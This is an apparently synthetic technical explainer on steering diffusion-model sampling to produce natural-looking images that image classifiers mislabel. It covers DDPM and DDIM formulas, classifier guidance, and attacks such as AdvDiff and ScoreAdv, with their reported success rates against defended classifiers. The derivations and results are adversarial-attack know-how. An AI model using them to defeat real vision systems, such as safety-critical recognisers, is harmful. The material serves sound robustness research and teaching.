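# Guiding diffusion model sampling toward classifier misclassification

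## How diffusion models make images, and what an adversarial image is

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "goldfish" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial image is deliberately made so that a classifier labels it wrongly while a person still labels it correctly. Attackers traditionally made such images by adding faint changes to an existing photograph. Since 2023 researchers have also made them with diffusion models, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps. An attacker can alter those steps to steer the result towards a natural-looking picture that the classifier mislabels.

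The interference nearly always takes the form of an extra term in the model's sampling formulas, so the formulas come first here.

### From image to noise and back

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard version, known by its initials as DDPM. It begins with a forward process that destroys an image. Write $x_0$ for a clean image. At each step $t$ from 1 to $T$ the forward process shrinks the current image a little and adds Gaussian noise (independent random numbers from a bell curve) of variance $\beta_t$:

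$$q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})=\mathcal N\left(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

Nothing here involves learning. Ho and colleagues fixed $T$ at 1,000 and let $\beta_t$ rise in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. Many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose, so there is a shortcut from the clean image to any step. With $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$,

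$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

On that schedule, the weight on the image is about 0.28 at step 500 and about 0.006 at step 1,000, so $x_T$ is effectively pure noise.

The reverse process runs the other way, from noise to finished image, and this is the part that needs a neural network. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, takes a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise in it. To train it, one picks a training image, a random step and a random $\epsilon$, mixes them with the shortcut formula, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. To make a new image, one draws $x_T$ at random and repeats

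$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z$$

until $t=0$. The bracketed part, with its factor, is the mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the next image. The last term is fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$, which the sampler leaves out at the final step.

A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture underneath it. Solving the shortcut formula for $x_0$ gives the clean-image estimate, the finished image as the model would guess it from step $t$:

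$$\hat x_{0|t}=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The estimate is important for attacks because it gives the classifier something like a normal picture while the sample itself is still full of noise. Any error in the predicted noise carries over to the estimate multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which on the schedule above is about 3.4 at step 500 and more than 150 at step 1,000. Estimates early in sampling are therefore crude and blurred, and only the later ones resemble the finished image. Ordinary DDPM sampling also relies on the estimate. As *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) explains, a DDPM step is equivalent to predicting $x_0$ and then drawing $x_{t-1}$ from the distribution that the forward process implies, given $x_t$ and that prediction.

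### Random and deterministic sampling

DDPM adds new randomness at every step, so the same starting noise can lead to very different pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the training objective depends only on how noisy each $x_t$ is, and not on the path between steps. A network trained the DDPM way therefore serves for a whole family of samplers:

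$$x_{t-1}=\hat x_{0|t}\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}+\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,\sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}+\sigma_t z$$

The first term is the clean-image estimate, scaled to the next noise level. The second adds back the right amount of the predicted noise, and the third is fresh noise. One value of $\sigma_t$ recovers DDPM. Setting $\sigma_t=0$ removes the randomness and gives DDIM, in which the starting noise alone fixes the picture. (The DDIM paper uses the symbol $\alpha_t$ for what Ho and colleagues call $\bar\alpha_t$, as *Lecture Notes in Probabilistic Diffusion Models* (2023) points out; the formulas here keep the bar.)

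DDIM also works with far fewer steps than DDPM. Song, Meng and Ermon compared the two samplers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They measured image quality by FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better. With 10 steps, DDIM scored 13.36 and DDPM scored 41.07. With 1,000 steps, DDIM scored 4.04 and DDPM scored 4.73, while a DDPM variant with larger noise did better than both, at 3.17. Attacks that compute gradients through the sampler often use DDIM, partly because it needs fewer steps.

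The other reason is that a deterministic sampler can run backward. Taking the DDIM update in the direction of more noise,

$$x_{t+1}=\hat x_{0|t}\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}+\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}$$

turns a given photograph into the noise that should regenerate it. This is DDIM inversion, and it is how an attacker can start from an existing photograph instead of a random draw. The inversion is only approximate, since undoing a step exactly would take the noise prediction at $x_{t+1}$, which one does not yet have, and the formula uses the prediction at $x_t$ in its place. The resulting error shrinks as the steps get finer. On the CIFAR-10 test set, Song, Meng and Ermon encoded and decoded images with the same number of steps each way and found a mean squared error per pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 1,000.

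### Working in a compressed space

Running a large network hundreds of times on every pixel takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the now common solution, which is to run the diffusion model on a smaller array called the latent. An autoencoder is trained first. Its encoder $\mathcal E$ compresses an image $x$ into the latent $z_0=\mathcal E(x)$, and its decoder $\mathcal D$ expands a latent back into an image, $\mathcal D(z_0)\approx x$. The diffusion model adds and removes noise only in the latent, and the decoder runs once at the end. The formulas above all still hold with $z_t$ in place of $x_t$. The word "latent" is also used more loosely. Ho and colleagues had already applied it to the noisy images of a pixel-space model, and in the attack literature it can mean any compressed or noisy array on which the diffusion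 model works.

Latent diffusion also takes in text, through cross-attention layers in the denoising network that connect each region of the latent with each word of a prompt. The attention weights form maps of which word affects which region. Because the classifier takes pixels, the classification signal an attacker uses has to pass through the decoder before it can reach the latent.

### Guidance

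A diffusion model that has learned from a million photographs produces some photograph or other. Guidance is the general name for steering it towards a particular one, and adversarial guidance borrows its machinery. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, introduced the form known as classifier guidance. They trained a classifier $p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$ on noisy images, so that it could name the class $y$ of a half-finished sample, and then asked what the next denoising step should look like if the finished image is to belong to class $y$. Bayes' rule gives

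$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)\ \propto\ p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;p_\phi(y\mid x_{t-1})$$

The first factor is the ordinary step, a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. When steps are small, the logarithm of the second factor is close to a straight line around $\mu$. A Gaussian multiplied by the exponential of a straight line is again a Gaussian with its mean moved, so the guided step is

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\left(\mu+s\,\Sigma\,g,\ \Sigma\right),\qquad g=\nabla_x\log p_\phi(y\mid x)\big|_{x=\mu}$$

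The scale $s$ sets the strength of the classifier guidance. Because DDIM has no random step to shift, Dhariwal and Nichol instead replace the noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ with $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(y\mid x_t)$ and leave the sampler unchanged.

This formula becomes an attack if $y$ is a wrong label and $p_\phi$ is the classifier under attack. Ho and Salimans (2022) observed in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that even ordinary classifier-guided sampling can be seen as a gradient-based adversarial attack on the guiding classifier. They worried that this was the only reason it scored well on quality measures built from classifiers.

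Dhariwal and Nichol's evidence on this point is mixed. They used an unconditional model (one without class labels) trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a gradient scale of 1, the classifier gave the desired class a probability of around 50%, but the pictures did not look like that class. Raising the scale to 10 brought the probabilities close to 100% and made the pictures match the class, and FID fell from 33.0 to 12.0. They report that they could increase the scale by an order of magnitude without producing adversarial examples. This is limited reassurance about attacks, because their classifier had been trained on noisy images and they were steering towards the class they wanted people to see. An attacker steers towards a class that people should not see, and usually faces a classifier trained only on clean photographs.

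Ho and Salimans got rid of the classifier. They trained one network to predict noise both with a class label or other condition $c$ and without one, by replacing the label with an empty marker $\varnothing$ in a random share of training examples. At sampling time they combine the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$$

The difference between the predictions is used in place of a classifier's gradient. If both predictions were exact, it would be, up to a constant, the gradient of an implicit classifier $p(c\mid x_t)\propto p(x_t\mid c)/p(x_t)$. With real networks, it is generally not the gradient of any function, and Ho and Salimans conclude that a step in this direction cannot count as an adversarial attack on a classifier. Many later papers write the same rule as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+w'\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)]$,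 where $w'=1+w$, so a guidance scale is ambiguous unless the convention is stated.

Classifier-free guidance gives better images than classifier guidance in practice. *Generative Models* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a classifier can ignore most of an image and still label it correctly, while the conditional model $p(x_t\mid c)$ has to account for the whole image. For the same reason, attacks usually use classifier-free guidance to keep the image in its true class and a separate signal from the victim classifier to exploit whatever that classifier ignores.

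### What counts as an adversarial image

The older kind of adversarial example starts from a correctly classified photograph $x$ and looks for a nearby $x'$ that the classifier $f$ gets wrong, where "nearby" means that no pixel changes by more than some small $\varepsilon$, or a similar limit in another norm. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find one. It repeats

$$x'\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x'+a\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x'}\mathcal L(f(x'),y)\big)$$

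which takes a step of size $a$ that increases the classification loss $\mathcal L$ for the true label $y$, then projects the result back within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The limit is there to settle the question of the true label. If the change is small enough, a person will still see the same thing.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the limit. (Their first author is Yang Song; Jiaming Song is the first author of the DDIM paper.) Let $\mathcal O$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let $o(x)$ be the label that a person gives to $x$. The unrestricted adversarial examples for a classifier $f$ are then

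$$\mathcal A_u=\{x\in\mathcal O:\ o(x)\neq f(x)\}$$

This set includes every perturbation-based example and many others. In the paper's stop sign example, an attacker limited to perturbations can put stickers on an existing sign, while an attacker without that limit can make a new sign, with a different font or size, that drivers still recognise but a classifier does not. The definition does not mention an original photograph. Diffusion attacks that edit a given photograph and those that generate an image from noise are both called "unrestricted", although they have to meet rather different standards.

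Without a pixel limit, the attacker needs another way to keep the image in its class. Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network $g(z,y)$ that turns a random noise vector $z$ and a class label $y$ into an image in a single pass. Their attack keeps the GAN fixed and searches over $z$ by gradient descent on three losses. The first favours images that the victim classifier confidently assigns to a chosen wrong label. The second penalises entries of $z$ that stray more than a small distance from a randomly drawn starting vector $z^0$, because otherwise the search might end at the same image every time. The third favours images that a separate classifier, trained along with the GAN, still assigns to the intended class. An optional variant also lets the search add a small, bounded amount of pixel noise to the output. None of this guarantees that a person will see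 the intended class, so the team showed each image to five crowd workers and took the majority label as the truth.

Diffusion attacks keep that basic idea but can alter the generation process at more points. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) adds the classifier's gradient to the denoising steps. Dai, Liang and Xiao argue that attacking a GAN requires one large change to a small noise vector, whereas a diffusion attack can spread many slight changes over the whole process.

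### Access, goals and measures

An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the victim, the classifier under attack. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute its gradients. In the transfer setting, the attacker has no contact with the victim while building the image and instead attacks a surrogate, a stand-in classifier with known weights, hoping the image will fool both. In the query setting, the attacker sends images to the victim and sees its response, which is used in the form of class probabilities in a score-based attack and only the predicted label in a decision-based attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, point out that most diffusion attacks without white-box access depend on transfer, so their strength varies with how closely the surrogate resembles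 the victim.

Attacks also differ in their goals. A targeted attack tries to raise $\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$, the victim classifier's log-probability for a particular wrong label $y_a$. An untargeted attack accepts any error, so it can lower the probability of the true label or raise that of the currently most likely wrong label. Targeted attacks are harder, and the success rate of one kind is a poor guide to that of the other.

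An attack's effectiveness is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of images that fool the victim, or by the remaining accuracy, the share that the victim still labels correctly. The two need not add up to 100%, because some papers calculate the success rate only over images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. Papers also define success differently. Song and colleagues kept only images that the victim got wrong, then counted how many of those crowd workers placed in the intended class. Many later papers report only the victim's error, so an image meant to show a cat would count as a success even if it actually showed a dog and the victim labeled it "dog".

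For image quality the most common figure is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. It passes two sets of images through Inception-V3, itself an image classifier, and compares the means $m$ and covariances $C$ of the internal features:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

FID scores a set of images and can't be used to judge a single one. The score also depends on which images the set is compared with. The same CIFAR-10 model from Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Small samples raise FID, so the 59.6 that Yuhang Chen and colleagues report for an attack on 1,000 photographs should not be compared directly with the 4.59 that Dhariwal and Nichol report for their guided model on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Comparing FIDs within one paper is much safer than comparing them between papers.

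LPIPS and SSIM compare two individual images. LPIPS measures the distance between their features in a trained network, so lower means more alike. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and higher means more alike. These metrics suit attacks that edit a photograph, because the original serves as the reference, but an image generated from noise has no original to compare with.

### Where the signal enters

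The methods differ mainly in when the misclassification signal enters the sampling process. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey, groups attacks on image classifiers by the role the diffusion model plays, with optimization of an inverted latent in one family and guidance during sampling in another. Grouping the methods by when the signal enters gives somewhat finer categories.

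- The classifier's gradient can go into every denoising step, just where Dhariwal and Nichol put theirs.
- It can go into every step together with a correction that holds the sample near what the diffusion model would have made unaided.
- Ordinary PGD steps can alter the picture directly, with denoising afterwards to clean up the traces.
- The attacker can recover the noise behind a given photograph by DDIM inversion and optimize that noise.
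- The signal can act on the attention maps inside the denoising network, or on the path that the inversion takes.
- The text can carry it, through a changed prompt, a small shift in the prompt's numerical embedding, or an editing instruction.

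## Adding the classifier's gradient to each denoising step

The most direct way to attack a classifier with a diffusion model is to take Dhariwal and Nichol's guided step, replace their classifier with the one under attack, and guide sampling toward a wrong label. Dai and colleagues did this in AdvDiff and also argued that adding the gradient at this step is justified in principle.

If a class-conditional diffusion model generates many pictures of a mushroom, a classifier $f$ will mislabel some of them. Those pictures are already unrestricted adversarial examples, and they look as natural as the others because they come from the same distribution. They are samples from $p(x\mid y,\ f(x)\neq y)$, the model's distribution for class $y$ restricted to the classifier's errors. An attacker could keep generating pictures until the classifier mislabeled one, but against a good classifier that would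 take a long time, so it would be better to sample from the restricted distribution directly. Each denoising step is a random draw, and Bayes' rule shows how to condition that draw on misclassification, so the gradient should go inside the sampling formula.

Dai and colleagues contrast adding the classifier's gradient to each denoising step with two alternatives. Earlier diffusion attacks such as AdvDiffuser insert PGD-like steps between the denoising steps. The denoiser then removes part of the perturbation, so the attacker needs larger steps, which reduce image quality. GAN attacks move the noise vector along a gradient, but the generator was trained only on unmodified random vectors and may handle the moved ones badly.

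Conditioning on the classifier's output does not guarantee a misclassified image. A diffusion model asked for a mushroom sometimes produces a picture that really does look like the target class, and the classifier is right to label it that way. Conditioning makes these pictures more likely along with the genuine errors, so the image still shows the requested class only if the diffusion model follows its label reliably.

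### How AdvDiff works

The attacker picks the true label $y$ and a target label $y_a$. (Dai and colleagues found that aiming for one specific wrong label was more effective than asking for any error.) Each step begins with an ordinary denoising step, using classifier-free guidance towards $y$, which gives $x_{t-1}$. The attack then shifts the result:

$$x^*_{t-1}=x_{t-1}+s\,\sigma_t^2\,g_{t-1},\qquad g_{t-1}=\nabla_x\log p_f(y_a\mid x)\big|_{x=x_{t-1}}$$

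Here $p_f$ is the victim's output probability, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise added at that step, and $s$ is a scale that the attacker chooses. Unlike PGD, the update has no sign function and no projection. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the victim's probability for $y_a$ approaches 1, so the guidance term gets smaller, whereas a PGD step keeps its full size.

A second form of guidance changes the starting noise. After a complete run, the attacker has a finished image $x_0$ that the victim can classify properly. AdvDiff takes the gradient there and adds it to the noise that the run began with:

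$$x_T\leftarrow x_T+\bar\sigma_T^2\,a\,\nabla_{x_0}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_0)$$

The variance $\bar\sigma_T^2=1-\bar\alpha_T$ is close to 1, so the scale $a$ sets the size of the change. The whole procedure is:

1. Draw random noise $x_T$.
2. For each $t$ from $T$ down to 1, take the ordinary step for label $y$, compute the victim's gradient at the result, and apply the first shift.
3. Classify the finished image and save it if the victim labels it $y_a$.
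4. Apply the second shift to $x_T$ and go back to step 2, for $N$ runs in total.

The diffusion model needs no retraining. On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues used $s=0.7$, $a=0.5$ and $N=5$, so each image can take up to five full sampling runs.

### The derivation and its approximations

The derivation appears in Dai, Liang and Xiao's *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff*. It follows the same route as classifier guidance, with $y_a$ as the class and the victim as the classifier. Bayes' rule multiplies the ordinary denoising step, a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$, by the victim's probability of $y_a$ and divides by $p(y_a\mid x_t)$. That divisor does not contain $x^*_{t-1}$, so it is a constant for this draw, and treating it as one costs nothing. The victim's probability depends on $x^*_{t-1}$ alone, because a noisier copy of an image adds no information to a cleaner one.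 Near $\mu$ its logarithm is roughly a straight line with slope $g=\nabla_\mu\log p_f(y_a\mid\mu)$ (a first-order Taylor expansion). Adding that line to the exponent of the Gaussian and completing the square gives

$$-\frac{\|x^*_{t-1}-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+(x^*_{t-1}-\mu)\cdot g=-\frac{\|x^*_{t-1}-\mu-\sigma_t^2 g\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

The result is a Gaussian with the same variance and its mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$, which explains the factor $\sigma_t^2$ in the update. The derivation gives $s=1$. Any other scale amounts to raising the victim's probability to the power $s$, so $s=0.7$ weakens the condition slightly. Dai and colleagues evaluate the gradient at $x_{t-1}$ instead of $\mu$, assuming that the fresh noise separating the two is small.

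These approximations are mild when the steps are small. The term $p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$ is a more serious problem. In Bayes' rule, it is the probability that the finished image will receive the label $y_a$, given the unfinished image $x_{t-1}$. This probability is an average over all the finished images that $x_{t-1}$ could lead to. Dhariwal and Nichol approximated such an average by training their classifier on noisy images. AdvDiff gives the noisy image to a classifier trained on clean photographs and uses the output as if it were the average. The derivation does not bound the resulting error.

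Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the victim cannot classify noisy inputs, so the guidance has little effect early in sampling. They suggest training a separate classifier for noisy images in future work. This might help less than it seems to, because a separate classifier may not make the same mistakes as the victim unless it is trained to reproduce the victim's answers.

The second guidance has a weaker justification. Its derivation also uses a Taylor expansion, this time around $x_T=x_0$, which assumes that the starting noise is close to the finished image. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, however, $x_T$ contains $x_0$ with a weight of only about 0.006. The use of Bayes' rule is also doubtful. If $y_a$ is the label of the existing $x_0$, then $x_T$ adds no information about it once $x_0$ is known, and an exact calculation would give no correction. If $y_a$ is the label of the next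 image, the correct gradient would run from that image back through every sampling step to $x_T$, and AdvDiff does not compute it. The second guidance is best understood as a heuristic, although it has the advantage of computing the victim classifier's gradient on a clean image.

### How the variance sets the size of the push

The shift is proportional to $\sigma_t^2$. In one dimension, suppose the gradient of the victim's log-probability is 2 and $s=0.7$. The shift is then $0.7\times 2\times\sigma_t^2=1.4\,\sigma_t^2$.

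- At $\sigma_t=0.5$ the shift is 0.35, or 0.7 of a standard deviation of that step's noise.
- At $\sigma_t=0.1$ the shift is 0.014, or 0.14 of a standard deviation.

The noise fell by a factor of 5 and the push by a factor of 25. Both are smaller on a standard schedule. With the common choice $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$, the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues has $\sigma_t\approx 0.14$ at the first denoising step and $0.1$ at step 500. A value of 0.5 would occur only in a sampler that takes far fewer and larger steps.

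This scaling helps image quality because the last steps determine fine texture, and a push there is so small that it is unlikely to leave visible noise. It also makes the attack harder, because the victim's gradient becomes informative only as the noise clears, when the push is already small. On the same schedule, the final 200 of the 1,000 steps account for only about 4% of the summed variance, so a constant gradient would deliver about 96% of its total push before then. At step 200 the image still contains noise with weight 0.58, against 0.81 for the clean image. To succeed, the attack has to rely on gradients from quite noisy images or on much stronger gradients late in the process.

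With deterministic sampling the formula stops working altogether. DDIM sets $\sigma_t=0$, so the shift is zero whatever the gradient. For DDIM, Dai and colleagues therefore switch to Dhariwal and Nichol's other rule, which subtracts the gradient, scaled by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, from the predicted noise. Putting this into the DDIM update moves the next image by $C_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_t)$. With $r_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, the coefficient is

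$$C_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;(r_t-r_{t-1})$$

For small steps this is about $\beta_t/2$, half the DDPM value, so the push still shrinks towards the end of sampling. However, the supplement then suggests replacing the coefficient with the adversarial guidance scale. If that scale is constant, the push no longer shrinks, and the rule comes closer to the fixed-size steps that Dai and colleagues criticise.

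This matters for interpreting the results because the ImageNet experiments used a latent diffusion model with 200 DDIM steps. The main formula, which includes $\sigma_t^2$, did not produce those results, and it is unclear exactly what $s=0.7$ multiplied. Only the experiments on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, used DDPM sampling, with 500 steps.

### AdvDiff's results against a known classifier

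On ImageNet, AdvDiff fooled a ResNet50 classifier 99.8% of the time and a WideResNet50-2 classifier 99.9% of the time. These figures are averages over five runs, and Dai and colleagues do not state the number of images. The table gives their success rates (%) for ResNet50 in three conditions: after normal training, after adversarial training on PGD examples, and behind DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model before classification.

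| Attack | Normal training | Adversarial training | Behind DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (pixel changes up to 8/255) | 95.1 | 56.2 | 22.2 |
| GAN attack of Song and colleagues, with BigGAN | 96.8 | 81.5 | 40.1 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4 | 90.6 | 28.9 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8 | 88.4 | 30.6 |
| AdvDiff | 99.8 | 92.4 | 41.6 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5 | 94.5 | 75.2 |

The untargeted version, which lowers the probability of the true label, does much better when DiffPure defends the classifier, but its images are lower quality. Every attack succeeds more than 90% of the time against the undefended classifier, so that column barely separates them. The gaps are larger in the other two columns, but the GAN attack also does far better than AutoAttack there. This suggests that part of the advantage comes from generating a new image rather than from the form of guidance.

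The 99.8% success rate makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is, for two reasons. The test counted any wrong label as a success, although the attack aims for a particular one. AdvDiff's images are also synthetic, so ResNet50 would have mislabelled some of them without guidance. Guidance probably accounts for most of the 99.8%, but the table does not show how much because it has no row for unguided images from the same model.

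AdvDiff did less well on MNIST, where it fooled the small LeNet5 network 94.2% of the time and ResNet18 92.1% of the time, while PGD fooled both more than 99% of the time. After adversarial training, AdvDiff still fooled them 88.6% and 86.5% of the time, compared with 25.6% and 20.8% for PGD. Dai and colleagues also trained a ResNet18 on 1,000 AdvDiff images per digit. Its accuracy under AdvDiff rose from 7.9% to about 32%, so most attacks still succeeded. They attribute this to the unlimited number of starting noises from which the attack can draw new images.

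For the ablations, they varied one setting at a time against ResNet50 on ImageNet and plotted the success rate with the Inception score, a measure of image quality. Their account of the plots gives directions more than amounts:

- The scales $s$ and $a$ both have a large effect on the success rate. At a value of 10, a large $s$ gives images with noisy textures and a large $a$ gives noisy images.
- More runs $N$ raise the success rate but disturb the starting noise and lower quality. Guidance during sampling already succeeds so often that they recommend a small $N$.
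- Guidance in the early steps has little effect, which they attribute to the noisy inputs.

The supplement also sets a "noise sampling step" to the range (0, 0.2] for ImageNet. If this is the part of the process that uses guidance, AdvDiff applied none during the first 80% of the steps there. That would be a sensible response to the noisy-input problem, but the attack would then influence only the end of the process, leaving most of the image's content to the diffusion model.

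### A product of two distributions

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, arrived at nearly the same update from the traditional definition of an adversarial example. The traditional attack minimises a weighted sum of two quantities, the distance $\mathcal D$ from an original image $x_{\mathrm{ori}}$ and a classification loss $\mathcal L$ for the target label. Zhang and colleagues turn each quantity into a probability distribution and multiply them:

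$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(x\mid x_{\mathrm{ori}},y_a)\ \propto\ \underbrace{e^{-c\,\mathcal L(x,y_a)}}_{p_{\mathrm{vic}}}\ \underbrace{e^{-\mathcal D(x_{\mathrm{ori}},x)}}_{p_{\mathrm{dis}}}$$

The victim distribution $p_{\mathrm{vic}}$ is high where the classifier outputs the target label, and the distance distribution $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is high near the original image. The adversarial distribution $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is proportional to their product, often called a product of experts, so an image must have a reasonably high value under both to be likely. The paper's first theorem shows that using Langevin dynamics to minimise the weighted sum from ordinary attacks produces samples from $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with random noise added at each step.

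This lets us choose the second factor freely. If $\mathcal D$ is the squared pixel distance, $p_{\mathrm{dis}}$ is a Gaussian around the original, which is a poor model of what people consider the same picture. Any distribution centred on the original can replace the Gaussian, and the choice implicitly defines the distance, as *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) restates it. Zhang and colleagues use a diffusion model fine-tuned on the single image $x_{\mathrm{ori}}$, so that it generates natural variations of that image. AdvDiff fits the same pattern with a broader second factor, the model's distribution for a whole class.

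To sample from the product, they divide the victim distribution evenly over the $T$ denoising steps, giving each step a factor $p_{\mathrm{vic}}^{1/T}$, and apply it to the clean-image estimate. Their second theorem shows that each step is then approximately Gaussian with mean

$$\mu_\theta(x_t)+\frac{c}{T}\,\Sigma_\theta(x_t)\,g,\qquad g=-\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\mathcal L(\hat x_{0|t},y_a)\big|_{x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t)}$$

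With cross-entropy loss, $-\mathcal L$ is the log-probability of the target, so this is AdvDiff's update with $c/T$ in place of $s$ and a different input to the classifier. (The gradient as written would be zero, because $\hat x_{0|t}$ depends on $x_t$ and not on $x_{t-1}$. Chen and colleagues restate the formula with $\hat x_{0|t-1}$, and the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues takes the gradient at $x_t$.) For $T=1{,}000$, the values of $c$ they tried, from 5 to 20, would make $c/T$ between 0.005 and 0.02, far below AdvDiff's 0.7. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the clean-image estimate divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and so enlarges the gradient when the image is noisy.

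Using the estimate solves part of the noisy-input problem because the classifier receives an input without noise, though early estimates are blurred and contain little for it to recognise. Chen and colleagues' query-based attack, which is active in only the last 5 of 20 denoising steps, instead gives the victim the partly denoised image itself, decoded to pixels. This takes less computation than evaluating through the estimate.

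The sampling is still approximate. Each step draws from its own factor as if that factor were already normalised, ignoring a normalising constant that depends on $x_t$. The finished image is therefore not an exact sample from $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$, and the product describes the attack's target more accurately than it describes the resulting images.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled from the victim distribution on MNIST without the second factor. The samples were vague digit shapes when the classifier was trained normally, and clear digits of the target class when it was adversarially trained. The gradient of a robust classifier therefore pulls samples towards the real appearance of the target class. This makes it harder to keep the original class visible when attacking a robust classifier, so the second factor has to be stronger.

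On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet50 with 1,000 photographs that contained no people, making one untargeted example from each. The white-box success rate was 84.5% at $c=5$, 88.4% at $c=10$ and 91.3% at $c=20$. Four attacks based on colour changes did as well or better, with rates between 90.4% and 94.2%, but the diffusion attack's changes were harder to notice. Human annotators saw each original next to its adversarial version and tried to pick the altered one, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. They chose wrongly 31.2%, 28.3% and 25.4% of the time as $c$ increased, against 2.6% to 16.9% for the colour attacks. This supports the claim that a learned distance hides changes better than a colour transformation does, but people still found the altered image about 70% of the time. The method also needs a separate fine-tuning run for every photograph, which Zhang and colleagues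 name as its main limitation.

### Training-free guidance with a reference photograph

*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) keeps AdvDiff's update and its repeated adjustment of the starting noise, and adds a reference photograph without fine-tuning. It uses a pretrained pixel-space model from OpenAI, 1,000 diffusion steps, an adversarial scale of 0.3 and three rounds of noise adjustment. Its derivation differs slightly from AdvDiff's because it conditions on the ordinary sample $\bar x_{t-1}$ and assumes a Gaussian around it, but it leads to the same $\sigma_t^2$ factor.

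The reference enters through a saliency map $m$, which marks the parts of the photograph that matter most to the victim when it recognises the true class. Huang and Tang compute it with ScoreCAM, a method that masks the image with each of the network's internal activation maps in turn and measures the class score that results. At each step they add noise to the reference until it matches the current noise level and blend it in:

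$$x_{t-1}=\tilde x_{t-1}\odot(1-m)+x^{\mathrm{ref}}_{t-1}\odot m$$

Here $\tilde x_{t-1}$ is the sample after the adversarial shift and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The blending preserves the subject of the photograph, but it also overwrites the adversarial shift wherever $m$ is close to 1. The attack therefore has to rely mostly on parts of the image that matter less to the victim classifier.

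Huang and Tang tested on 1,000 ImageNet validation images and counted an attack as successful only if the victim model gave the chosen target label. White-box success against ResNet-50 was 97.6% for ScoreAdv and 92.1% for AdvDiff. Dai and colleagues reported 99.8% for AdvDiff, and the stricter definition of success may explain part of the difference. Against the vision transformer ViT-B, AdvDiff did slightly better than ScoreAdv, at 90.1% to 88.7%. Replacing ScoreAdv's saliency method, ScoreCAM, with the older GradCAM lowered success against ResNet-50 to 92.6% and raised FID from 44.9 to 56.8. Huang and Tang's comparison of image quality omits AdvDiff, the most similar method, so it does not measure the benefit of the reference photograph over plain guidance.

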